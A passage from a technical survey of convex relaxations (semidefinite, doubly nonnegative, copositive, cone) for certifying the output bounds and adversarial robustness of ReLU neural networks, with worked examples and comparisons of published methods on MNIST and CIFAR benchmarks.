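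They also multiplied the limits on different inputs, such as (x₁ − l₁)(u₂ − x₂) ≥ 0, and found no improvement. The product that repaired the single-neuron certificate instead combined a limit on the input with an inequality on the neuron's output.

The bound has more room to tighten in deeper networks. For random networks with ten inputs and one hidden layer, DeepSDP's bound averaged 1.12, while the exact maximum averaged 1.07. With two hidden layers, the averages were 2.52 and 2.04.

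### Multiplying every pair of linear inequalities

Instead of guessing which products matter, one can include all of them. This idea goes back to a general technique for nonconvex problems by Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams. A network with n₀ inputs in a box and n ReLUs has 2n₀ + 2n linear inequalities, namely two limits per input and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each neuron. Multiplying every pair gives the following numbers of constraints:

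| Network | Linear inequalities | Pairwise products | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, one neuron | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Bollig's network | 10 | 45 | 6 |
| 784 inputs, 500 neurons | 2,568 | 3,296,028 | 1,285 |

The standard program already includes some of these products. Multiplying the two limits on an input gives the box constraint, and multiplying a neuron's own two inequalities gives its ReLU equation, except that the equation has "= 0" where the product has "≥ 0".

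The network max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows what the rest can do. Its true maximum is 2, and the standard certified bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.414. Slope coupling doesn't change this bound, because yᵢqⱼ averages ½ for both pairs in the worst mixture. There are eight linear inequalities and therefore 28 products, 24 of which are new. Together they lower the bound to √10 − 1, or about 2.162. The certificate needs only two of the new ones. With a = √10/4, it says that 4a − 1 − y₁ − y₂ is the sum of

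- (1 + x₂)(y₁ − x₁ − x₂) + (1 − x₂)(y₂ − x₁ + x₂), the two new products
- a(1 − x₁²) + (1.4a − 1)(1 − x₂²), from the box
- 2a[y₁(x₁ + x₂ − y₁) + y₂(x₁ − x₂ − y₂)], from the ReLU equations
- a(y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − 1/a)² + a(y₁ − y₂ − (1 + 1/(2a))x₂)², the squares.

The other 22 new products can't improve on this. In the vector picture, with the height as the first coordinate, take

X₁ = (0.897, 0, −0.441), X₂ = (0, 1, 0), Y₁ = (1.081, 0.816, −0.221) and Y₂ = (1.081, −0.816, −0.221).

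Up to rounding, these vectors satisfy all 28 products, and the heights of Y₁ and Y₂ add up to 2.162.

We can state all the product constraints together by putting the number 1 and all the quantities that must be nonnegative, such as y, q, x − l and u − x, in one vector. The matrix of average products of its entries is positive semidefinite, as for any mixture, and the product constraints require every entry of this matrix to be nonnegative. A matrix with both properties is called doubly nonnegative, and the resulting program is the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

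In this form, linear equations link the entries of the vector. For example, x − l and u − x must add up to u − l. If an equation a(v) = 0 holds only on average, individual points of the mixture may violate it. Brown and colleagues therefore also require a(v)² to average 0, which forces every point of the mixture to satisfy the equation. They prove that the products of all pairs of listed inequalities then follow from the nonnegative entries. Substituting the equations, as DeepSDP does, also makes every point obey them. Brown and colleagues' version also splits every input into a positive and a negative part, as if it passed through two ReLUs. The split adds more products, so their version can give a better bound than the 28 products above.

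Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) proved in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* that nonnegative combinations of the products of y, q and 1, together with the ReLU equations, include all of DeepSDP's ReLU constraints. These combinations also include the O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraints, which control engineers developed in the 1960s for any function with limited slope. Adding either family to the full set of products therefore doesn't tighten the certificate.

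### A loss that no pairwise product removes

The six-neuron network |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x| on the unit disc has a maximum of 2 and a certified bound of 2.121. Multiplying its ReLU inequalities together doesn't lower this bound.

To see this, let Zᵢ be the vector for the pre-activation of neuron i in the worst mixture, and let e be the vertical unit vector. All the pre-activations average 0, so every Zᵢ is horizontal. The neuron's output vector is the highest point of its sphere in the vector picture, which is

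Yᵢ = Zᵢ/2 + ‖Zᵢ‖e/2.

The vector for qᵢ is Yᵢ − Zᵢ, or −Zᵢ/2 + ‖Zᵢ‖e/2. The twelve vectors for the y's and q's therefore all have the form ±Zᵢ/2 + ‖Zᵢ‖e/2. The dot product of any two of them is

¼(‖Zᵢ‖‖Zⱼ‖ ± Zᵢ·Zⱼ),

which is nonnegative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a neuron's own y and q it is exactly 0, as the ReLU equation requires.

The linear inequalities 1 − u·x ≥ 0, one for each unit vector u, describe the disc even though it has no flat sides. Using them in products doesn't help either, because the worst mixture already satisfies the resulting constraints. In that mixture, x averages 0, each squared coordinate averages ½, and the product of the two coordinates averages 0. The product (1 − u·x)(1 − v·x) therefore averages 1 + ½u·v, which is at least ½. The product of 1 − u·x with any y or q averages at least 0.354 − 0.25, which is also positive.

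The dot-product argument works in any dimension for every network that sums absolute values over a ball, so multiplying the ReLU inequalities together doesn't change the worst-case factor of √(π/2) for these networks.

### Requiring every point of the mixture to be nonnegative

The six-neuron mixture passes all these tests because they only concern averages, and neurons may still output negative numbers at individual points. For example, if w₁ = (1, 0), the neuron with pre-activation w₁·x outputs 0.354 − 0.5 = −0.146 at x = (−1, 0).

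If y and q are nonnegative at every point of a mixture and yq averages 0, then yq is 0 at every point, so each point satisfies the ReLU constraints exactly. A matrix is called completely positive if it is a sum of products ppᵀ in which no vector p has a negative entry. Brown and colleagues proved that replacing "doubly nonnegative" with "completely positive" makes the relaxation exact for ReLU networks of any depth, provided the input set is bounded and defined by linear inequalities. Every other condition in their program is linear.

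In the certificate, the remainder now has to be nonnegative only when all the listed quantities are, as they always are in the actual network. A symmetric matrix is called copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative for all vectors without negative entries. For example, the matrix of the form 2ab is copositive but not positive semidefinite.

The program is convex and describes the verification problem exactly, but that problem is NP-hard, so the program had to be hard to solve too. The difficulty lies in the matrix constraints, since deciding whether a matrix is copositive is coNP-complete and deciding whether one is completely positive is NP-hard. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) cites this intractability as its reason for using nonnegative combinations of products instead.

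The usual substitute for copositivity is to require that the matrix be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. This is the certificate side of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. It is exact for matrices with up to four rows. The classic counterexample has five. Arrange five nonnegative numbers a₁, …, a₅ in a circle and consider

h = Σ aᵢ² − 2 Σ (products of neighbours) + 2 Σ (products of non-neighbours).

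This form is never negative for nonnegative numbers, but we can't prove this using the substitute. The matrix with 1 on the diagonal, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 for neighbours and 0 for non-neighbours is doubly nonnegative, yet h averages 5 − 10 × 0.618 ≈ −1.18 for this matrix.

### All the quadratic constraints that ReLUs satisfy

Copositive matrices also characterize the quadratic constraints that n ReLUs satisfy. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* gives all such constraints without linear or constant terms. Once we fix which neurons are on, each pre-activation is |zᵢ| or −|zᵢ| and each output is |zᵢ| or 0, so the constraint becomes a quadratic form in the |zᵢ|. These can be any nonnegative numbers, so the constraint holds for this pattern exactly when the form's matrix is copositive. The constraint is valid if the matrix for each of the 2ⁿ patterns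 is copositive.

For a single neuron, the constraint αz² + 2βzy + γy² ≥ 0 reduces to α ≥ 0 when the neuron is off (y = 0) and to α + 2β + γ ≥ 0 when it is on (y = z).

With two or more neurons, only the ReLU and its mirror image min(0, z), each applied entrywise, satisfy every constraint on the list. No quadratic form can distinguish them, because reversing the signs of all inputs and outputs turns one function into the other but leaves the form unchanged. A linear constraint such as y ≥ 0 does distinguish them.

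The number of conditions grows quickly compared with the weaker families:

| Neurons | Slope coupling | New products of ReLU inequalities | Copositivity conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 180 | 1,024 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499,000 | 2⁵⁰⁰ |

The paper tests the full list on a feedback system with four ReLUs, whose influence on the rest of the system grows with a parameter. The full list proves stability up to a parameter value of about 1.10, while the products of y and q prove it only up to about 0.70. According to the paper, this suggests that the products are a strictly smaller family, even with copositive weights.

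That can't explain the gap. Suppose a constraint is strictly positive at every nonzero combination of pre-activations and outputs that the ReLUs can produce. Adding a large enough multiple of each yᵢqᵢ, which is 0 for a ReLU, makes the constraint's form copositive in the y's and q's. With exact copositivity tests, both methods would therefore prove stability over the same range. The gap comes from the substitute for copositivity, which is exact for the sixteen four-row matrices in the full list but not for the single eight-row matrix that the products require.

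Splitting the problem by on/off pattern can therefore be useful when there are only a few neurons. It was also fast on this system, taking 22.1 seconds for 20 parameter values, compared with 17.5 seconds for the constraint products.

For Lipschitz constants, the constraints describe the differences between two inputs, so there are two on/off patterns to choose and 4ⁿ conditions. The small network whose Lipschitz bound improved in this way has three neurons, and computing the better bound took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The paper also derives a simple coupling constraint for differences from the full list:

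(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ 0.

This coupling is valid, unlike the one in the original LipSDP. If Δz₁ and Δz₂ have the same sign, so do Δy₁ and Δy₂. Otherwise Δy₁Δy₂ is at least Δz₁Δz₂, and the left side is at least Δz₁² + Δz₂². However, the coupling did not improve the bound for the three-neuron network.

### Products of higher degree

A matrix indexed by 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs only has room for pairwise products. The sum-of-squares hierarchy includes higher-degree products by enlarging the matrix. At level k, the matrix has a row for each product of up to k variables, and the S-procedure with constant multipliers is the first level. Azuma and colleagues explain that, for bounded problems of this kind, a standard theorem guarantees that the bounds converge to the true maximum as k grows.

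With N variables, the matrix has (N + k)!/(N! k!) rows:

| Network | Variables | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, one neuron | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Bollig's network | 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 |
| 2 inputs, 10 neurons | 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 |
| 784 inputs, 500 neurons | 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | 354,463,395 |

For the last network, just storing half of the symmetric level-2 matrix in ordinary precision would take about 2.7 terabytes.

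Using several small matrices for groups of variables that occur together can greatly reduce computation. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) use this idea in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* to prove that no point of the network's constraint set exceeds a given bound. Azuma and colleagues' exactness theorem for pairs of neurons also relies on a small block for each pair.

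Another hierarchy, by Pablo Parrilo, starts from the doubly nonnegative relaxation and approaches the completely positive one. On the certificate side, it multiplies a form by a positive factor before trying to prove that the form is nonnegative. For the form h on the circle of five numbers, multiplying by their sum is enough:

(a₁ + … + a₅)h = Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁ + aᵢ₊₂ + aᵢ₊₃ − aᵢ₊₄)² + 4 Σ aᵢaᵢ₊₁aᵢ₊₃,

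where the indices go around the circle. Nothing on the right can be negative when the aᵢ are nonnegative, so neither can h.

Such hierarchies also become exact only in the limit. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) concludes that they grow too fast for networks of realistic size, and uses only the lowest level.

### How much the products help in practice

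Brown and colleagues tested the doubly nonnegative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. They drew all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, let both inputs range from −1 to 0.1, and computed the exact answers by mixed-integer programming. The relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. DeepSDP was sometimes exact, and Raghunathan and colleagues' program never was. Both had median errors orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative relaxation's.

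They also removed one group of constraints at a time from the relaxation. Without the nonnegative entries, the relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000. Without the squared versions of the network's equations, it ranged from 63 to 40,000. Removing the linear equations for the input set loosened the bounds the least, and some remained exact.

These numbers make the older methods look worse than they are. DeepSDP and the program of Raghunathan and colleagues lack some of the same constraints as the stripped-down programs, but their errors were considerably smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the limits the older methods add on individual neurons. A relative error can also be huge just because the true value is close to 0.

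*(DNN)²* extends these experiments to wider and deeper networks, again with random weights and two inputs. One series varies the width of a single hidden layer, and the other varies the number of hidden layers, with four neurons in each. For each configuration, the paper compares the bounds with exact answers on 100 networks. The standard semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

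The paper's solver did somewhat worse than the relaxation itself. It searches for a matrix Y with only two columns and sets Z = YYᵀ (Burer–Monteiro factorisation), instead of searching for the full matrix Z. This makes Z positive semidefinite automatically, and the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver, KNITRO, which starts from the network's state at the centre of the input box, may get stuck at a local optimum. It found the relaxation's true optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration.

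A local optimum is not a valid bound here. The bound is the value of the worst mixture, and a solver that misses this mixture reports a value that is too optimistic. Proving the bound therefore requires multipliers that certify it. In earlier work on the standard relaxation, the multipliers at a solution were usually unique, so one could compute them directly and check the remainder's matrix. With product constraints, many multipliers fit the same solution, and only some of them may give a valid certificate. *(DNN)²* searches for those that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the remainder's matrix. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the bound is proved.

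The search never certified a wrong solution. In 0.075% of cases it failed because the solver ran out of time, even though the bound matched the exact answer.

The speed advantage is less clear. On a series of toy networks with k inputs and k neurons per layer, a standard interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11. The factorised version was slower on the smallest networks, but its solving time grew roughly linearly. However, these times don't include the search for multipliers, which is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original. The paper leaves a faster search to future work, and notes that the search can stop as soon as it finds any valid multipliers.

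It is also unknown whether the relaxation remains exact for larger, trained networks. Random networks with two inputs and a few neurons provide little evidence about this. Unless P = NP, the relaxation can't be exact for every network, because the hardness of approximating a network's maximum applies to the relaxation too.

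## Cutting planes, branching and cheaper relaxations

Including every product constraint is impractical for a large network, so optimisers usually add fewer. They solve the relaxation and look for an inequality that holds for the network but fails for the mixture that attains the relaxation's bound. Adding this inequality, called a cutting plane or cut, rules out that mixture.

### The upper edge of the triangle

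When a ReLU's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies the chord inequality y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this inequality defines a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's curve on the interval.

Take y = max(0, x) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, and let the network's output be y − ¾x. The chord inequality is y ≤ ¾(x + 1), so the output is at most ¾, which is the true maximum. The S-procedure without the chord proves only 7/8:

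7/8 − y + ¾x = ⅛(x + 1)(3 − x) + ½y(x − y) + ½(y − ½x − 1)².

The worst mixture consists of the inputs 2 and −2 with probabilities 5/8 and 3/8. Its average input is ½ and its average output y is 5/4, but the chord's value at ½ is only 9/8. The chord inequality therefore cuts off this mixture, and adding it makes the bound exact. Both points of the mixture lie on the ReLU's curve, but −2 is outside the interval, and the chord is below the curve at that point. Brown and colleagues describe such cases in the vector picture, and others where the cut is redundant.

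Many semidefinite verifiers also limit each neuron's output by the constraint y(u − y) ≥ 0. The mixture above satisfies this limit, so the cut is still needed. On −9 ≤ x ≤ 1, however, the chord inequality already follows from the other constraints:

(x + 9)/10 − y = (1/100)(1 − x)(x + 9) + ⅕y(x − y) + ⅘y(1 − y) + ((x + 9)/10 − y)².

A similar identity holds whenever −l ≥ u, so for a single neuron with an output limit, the cut helps only if the interval extends further above zero than below it.

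Triangles alone do badly when neurons share inputs, as in the earlier example max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) on the box from −1 to 1. If we add this network's output to that of the single neuron above, with separate inputs, the combination of both methods beats each of them:

| Relaxation | y − ¾x | Two-neuron network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles only | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Semidefinite, no chords | 0.875 | 2.414 | 3.289 |
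| Semidefinite with chords | 0.75 | 2.414 | 3.164 |
| True maximum | 0.75 | 2 | 2.75 |

### One matrix for each pair of layers

LayerSDP (Batten, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Zheng, 2021) adds the chord inequality for every neuron and splits the large matrix into smaller ones, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. This split is possible because every constraint in the original program of Raghunathan and colleagues involves either a single layer or two neighbouring ones. LayerSDP requires consecutive matrices to agree on the layer they share. Matrices that agree in this way always fit together into one large positive semidefinite matrix, so the splitting alone doesn't change the bound.

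With 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, one matrix with 1,585 rows becomes one with 885 rows and seven with 201. According to Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, each step of an interior-point solver takes time of order

n³m + n²m² + m³,

where n is the number of rows of the largest matrix and m is the number of equations, including one for each inequality. A single cut raises m by one, which costs almost nothing, but doubling m multiplies the last term by eight. Doubling n multiplies the first term by eight. The agreement conditions between neighbouring matrices also add to m, so they use up part of what the smaller matrices save.

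### Taking the variance out of the mixture

A mixture causes no loss if all its points coincide and satisfy the constraints, so limiting the mixture's spread can tighten the relaxation. Let t be a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs. Its variance in the mixture is ⟨t²⟩ − ⟨t⟩², which is never negative. Requiring this variance to be 0 excludes none of the network's actual input-output pairs, but the condition is not convex, because averaging two points with different values of t creates variance.

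*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* handles this condition with linear cuts. It divides the range of t into pieces. On a piece from p to q, every real point satisfies (t − p)(q − t) ≥ 0, which limits the variance. The network's actual point lies in one of the pieces, so any linear inequality that holds on every piece is valid. A linear program searches for a valid inequality that the current mixture violates. The gap shrinks to zero as the number of cuts grows, but every round requires solving the full-size semidefinite program again.

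Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio use only one direction per matrix in their method, IterSDP. For the last matrix, this direction is the network's output, so all points of the mixture must have the same output. This is enough to make the upper bound exact for the neuron y = max(0, x) on −9 ≤ x ≤ 1, whose worst mixture has the outputs 4 and 0. If y equals the same positive number θ at every point, the ReLU equation ⟨xy⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ gives ⟨x⟩ = θ, so θ ≤ 1.

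To avoid the nonconvex condition, the algorithm starts from a known upper bound d and solves a semidefinite program to find s, the smallest average of (output − d)² over all allowed mixtures. The network attains its true maximum v at a real point, which is itself an allowed mixture, so s ≤ (d − v)². Since v ≤ d, it follows that v ≤ d − √s, which is the next bound. For the neuron above, this lowers the bound from 1.5625 to about 1.015 and then to exactly 1.

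For the earlier matrices, Lan and colleagues add up the equations y = z of all neurons that are always on and require the sum to hold at every point of the mixture. Substituting z for y in each of these neurons would be at least as strong. IterSDP reports the average output of the mixture found by the solver as its final bound. This bound is valid if the solver reaches the exact optimum, but could be too optimistic if the solution is slightly inaccurate.

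### Branching on one direction per neuron

*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, identifies directions along which zero variance makes the relaxation exact. The matrix of the quadratic form y² − yz has at most one negative eigenvalue. Suppose the weighted sum given by the corresponding eigenvector has no variance. Variance in the other directions can only raise the average of y² − yz above its value at the mixture's average point. The average is 0, so y² − yz ≤ 0 at that point. The average point also satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, which give y² − yz ≥ 0, so y² − yz = 0 and the point lies on the ReLU's curve. If this holds for every neuron, the average point is a real state of the network, and the bound is exact.

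Their method, BaBSDP, replaces the zero-variance condition with (t − p)(q − t) ≥ 0, where p and q are lower and upper bounds on t. For the neuron on −9 ≤ x ≤ 1, t is proportional to x + 0.414y, which ranges from −9 to 1.414. The left side averages about −7.8 in the worst mixture, so the constraint cuts off that mixture even before any branching.

If the resulting bound isn't good enough, BaBSDP halves the range of one t and solves a separate program for each half. The worse of the two results is the new bound. A range of width q − p allows a variance of at most (q − p)²/4, so each half allows only a quarter as much, but there are now two programs to solve instead of one, each about as large as LayerSDP's. The algorithm splits the direction that contributes most to the violation of a ReLU equation, continues with the subproblem that has the worst bound, and stops as soon as the claim is proved.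 In principle it can get arbitrarily close to the exact maximum, but with hundreds of directions to split this could take far too long.

Both papers tested the first 100 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. A 6×100 network has five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the share of images certified and the average time per image in seconds. The comparison method is β-CROWN, a bound propagation method that branches on whether neurons are on or off.

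| Network | Limit from attack | Original program | LayerSDP | BaBSDP | IterSDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 91% | 52% (6,760) | 75% (1,034–1,414) | 80% (1,379) | 83% (3,749) | 78% (238) |
| MNIST 9×100 | 86% | 22% (2,148) | 35% (446) | 47% (625) | 47% (625) | 69% (461) |
| MNIST 6×200 | 96% | 76% (25,850) | 92% (3,180) | 93% (3,875) | 94% (5,597) | 84% (190) |
| MNIST 8×1024, change 0.1 | 89% | failed | 83% (1,883) | – | 86% (2,509) | – |
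| MNIST 8×1024, change 0.3 | 34% | failed | 28% (404) | – | 33% (817) | – |
| CIFAR-10 3×20 | 20% | 16% (7,804) | 17% (3,663) | 18% (5,315) | 18% (4,264) | 17% (0.2–0.3) |

The semidefinite methods all used neuron bounds from the same tool, so better bounds don't explain the gains among them. LayerSDP's improvement over the original program must come from the chord inequalities, except in any runs where the solver failed. BaBSDP and IterSDP improve further by reducing the spread of the mixture. Since the ReLU constraints are exact, all of these gains come from reducing the S-procedure's own loss.

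Depth is still a problem. On the 9×100 network, the best semidefinite result is 39 points below the upper bound from the attack, and β-CROWN does much better. (Both papers report exactly 47% and 625 seconds for this network despite using different methods, so one entry may be a copying error.) Exact solvers don't provide a better reference value here. On the two 8×1024 networks, mixed-integer programming certified only 67% and 7% of the images, fewer than IterSDP, presumably because most of the unsolved cases timed out.

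### All wrong classes in one program

These methods solve a separate program for each wrong class, so a CIFAR-100 image needs 99. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* includes the choice of class in a single program. Every wrong class j gets a variable βⱼ with βⱼ² = βⱼ, and the βⱼ add up to 1, so exactly one of them is 1. The program maximises the sum of each βⱼ times the score of class j, minus the score of the right class. Before relaxation, this gives exactly the worst result over all wrong classes. After relaxation, different points of the mixture may correspond to different classes, so the bound can be looser than that of separate programs with the same constraints, but never tighter.

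The paper also removes neurons that are always on, by expressing them through earlier layers. The ReLU equations then contain products of neurons from non-adjacent layers, for which LayerSDP's small matrices have no entries. The paper replaces these products with linear upper and lower bounds, which turns the equations into weaker inequalities. Removing the neurons cut the new program's solving time by more than 60% on images where always-on neurons clearly outnumbered those that switch.

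Solving only one program leaves time for more product constraints. The experiments used all candidate products on two networks and 60% on the third, whereas an earlier method that solves one program per class used 10%. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified, with seconds per image in brackets.

| Network | One program, most products | One per class, 10% of products | LayerSDP |
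|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9×100 | 25 of 96 (5,896) | 41 of 96 (3,699) | 41 of 96 (559) |
| MNIST 9×200 | 71 of 100 (5,054) | 56 of 100 (12,184) | 56 of 100 (906) |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 (2,091) | one image only (92,776) | one image only (72,136) |

On both MNIST networks, adding 10% of the products to LayerSDP's constraints made the method 7 to 13 times slower and certified no additional images. The paper nevertheless says that these products improve the certification rate. More products may have helped on the 9×200 network, but the new method differs in several other ways, so we can't tell from the table. On the 9×100 network, even adding all the products didn't make up for what was lost by merging and removing neurons.

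The single program's advantage is much clearer with many classes. For one CIFAR-100 image, it took 35 minutes, while LayerSDP took about 20 hours (72,136 seconds), which amounts to 99 programs of about 12 minutes each. In a separate test, the single program's running time stayed roughly constant as the number of classes varied from 5 to 67. The CIFAR-100 result is less impressive as a robustness guarantee, because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and the certificates cover changes of at most 0.001 per pixel.

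### Keeping only pairs of variables

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, avoid large matrices altogether. They start from the triangles and add new unknowns for a few selected products. Each product of two variables a and b has to satisfy the four inequalities that come from multiplying the limits on a by those on b. It also has to satisfy

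⟨ab⟩² ≤ ⟨a²⟩⟨b²⟩,

which says that a 2×2 matrix is positive semidefinite. Solvers handle this as a second-order cone constraint, which is much cheaper than a condition on a large matrix. In the ReLU equation, the selected products appear explicitly, and an interval accounts for all the others.

For the two-neuron network above, with all products selected, this gives an upper bound on y₁ + y₂ of 2√2, or about 2.83, compared with 3 from the triangles and 2.41 from the semidefinite program. The first neuron's equation is y₁² = x₁y₁ + x₂y₁. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ ≥ 0, x₁y₁ is at most y₁. Since (1 + x₂)(2 − y₁) ≥ 0, x₂y₁ is at most 2 + 2x₂ − y₁. Adding these gives y₁² ≤ 2 + 2x₂, and likewise y₂² ≤ 2 − 2x₂. Therefore y₁² + y₂² ≤ 4, which implies y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2√2.

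Checking pairs isn't enough to guarantee that a larger matrix is positive semidefinite. Suppose ⟨a²⟩, ⟨b²⟩ and ⟨c²⟩ are 1 and the three products ⟨ab⟩, ⟨bc⟩ and ⟨ca⟩ are −1. Each pair passes the test, but (a + b + c)² would average 3 − 6 = −3. If all three programs use the same limits and linear constraints, the cone bound lies between the linear and semidefinite bounds.

Maleki and colleagues keep at most 32 products per hidden layer. They rank the neurons that can switch by the width of their pre-activation interval times an estimate of how strongly they affect the claim, and then score pairs of variables in a similar way. The selection is repeated for every image and every wrong class. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they obtained these results:

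| Method | Images certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | – |
| Cone program | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite program | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| All three in sequence | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| In sequence, with a faster semidefinite stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| Limit from attack | 90.00% | – |

The full matrix certified another 34% of the images but took about 1,000 times as long as the cone program. Running the methods in sequence can avoid most of this time by trying the fastest one first for each wrong class, moving to the next only if it fails, and stopping work on an image once the semidefinite program fails for any class.

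It is harder to tell how much the selected products contribute. On a small convolutional MNIST network with changes of up to 0.01, the linear method certified no images and the cone program certified 86.67%, a surprisingly large gain for so few products. The two methods ran in different software, though, and a linear program with the same solver and neuron limits as the cone program would show how much of the gain comes from the products.

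On networks trained to be easy to certify, the cone program usually matched or slightly beat α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching. The differences were mostly one or two percentage points on 300 images. For one MNIST network, the cone program certified 94.67% of the images, the upper limit set by an attack, while α,β-CROWN certified 93.33%. When Maleki and colleagues increased the allowed input change for this network from 0.1 to 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. The cone program finished but certified only 7.33% of the images, compared with an attack limit of 34.33%.

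### A cheaper test for the remainder

One can also simplify the certificate instead of the mixture, by checking the remainder with a stricter but cheaper test that may reject some multipliers that would have worked. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use such a test to improve SDP-CROWN for inputs in a ball. Their certificate needs a number σ for which σI − M is positive semidefinite, where M depends on a layer's weights and multipliers. Instead of computing eigenvalues, they choose positive scaling factors lᵢ and require, for every row i,

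σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + the sum of (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the smallest valid σ is its largest eigenvalue, 5. The test gives 6 with equal scaling factors and 5 with the factors 1 and 2. For larger matrices, the test can give a σ larger than necessary even with the best factors, because it ignores the signs of the entries.

This test and the 2×2 conditions of Maleki and colleagues are dual forms of the same simplification. A remainder passes the test for some scaling factors exactly when it is a sum of squares that each involve at most two variables. The square (a + b + c)², used above to detect the false mixture, is never negative but fails the test.

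Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of looseness. Geometric loss arises when a method replaces the set of possible pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the linear bound on the ReLUs is not the best one for that set. α-CROWN has only geometric loss, since it uses a box and its linear bounds are optimal for that box. SDP-CROWN adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, but the ellipsoid can still be much too wide in some directions. SDP-CROWN also takes its slopes from α-CROWN. The new method keeps the exact image of the input ball under the first layer's weights and chooses the slopes freely.

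In their comparison, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, the exact image of the ball tightened them further, and optimising the scaling factors helped again. Both sources therefore mattered on ordinary networks. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, the variants hardly differed, because the simpler sets were already nearly exact. These are the shares of images certified on the ordinary networks:

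| Network | Limit from attack | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 98% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 98.5% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 75.5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

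The new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image without branching, and between 7 and 49 seconds with it. β-CROWN took more than 100 seconds on all five networks. Branching is fast because Chiu and colleagues compute the term with M, which is the slowest to compute, only once. They keep its multipliers and scaling factors fixed after the first solution and adjust only the remaining ones for each subproblem. The bounds for the subproblems stay valid, but they may be looser than if all the multipliers were chosen again each time.
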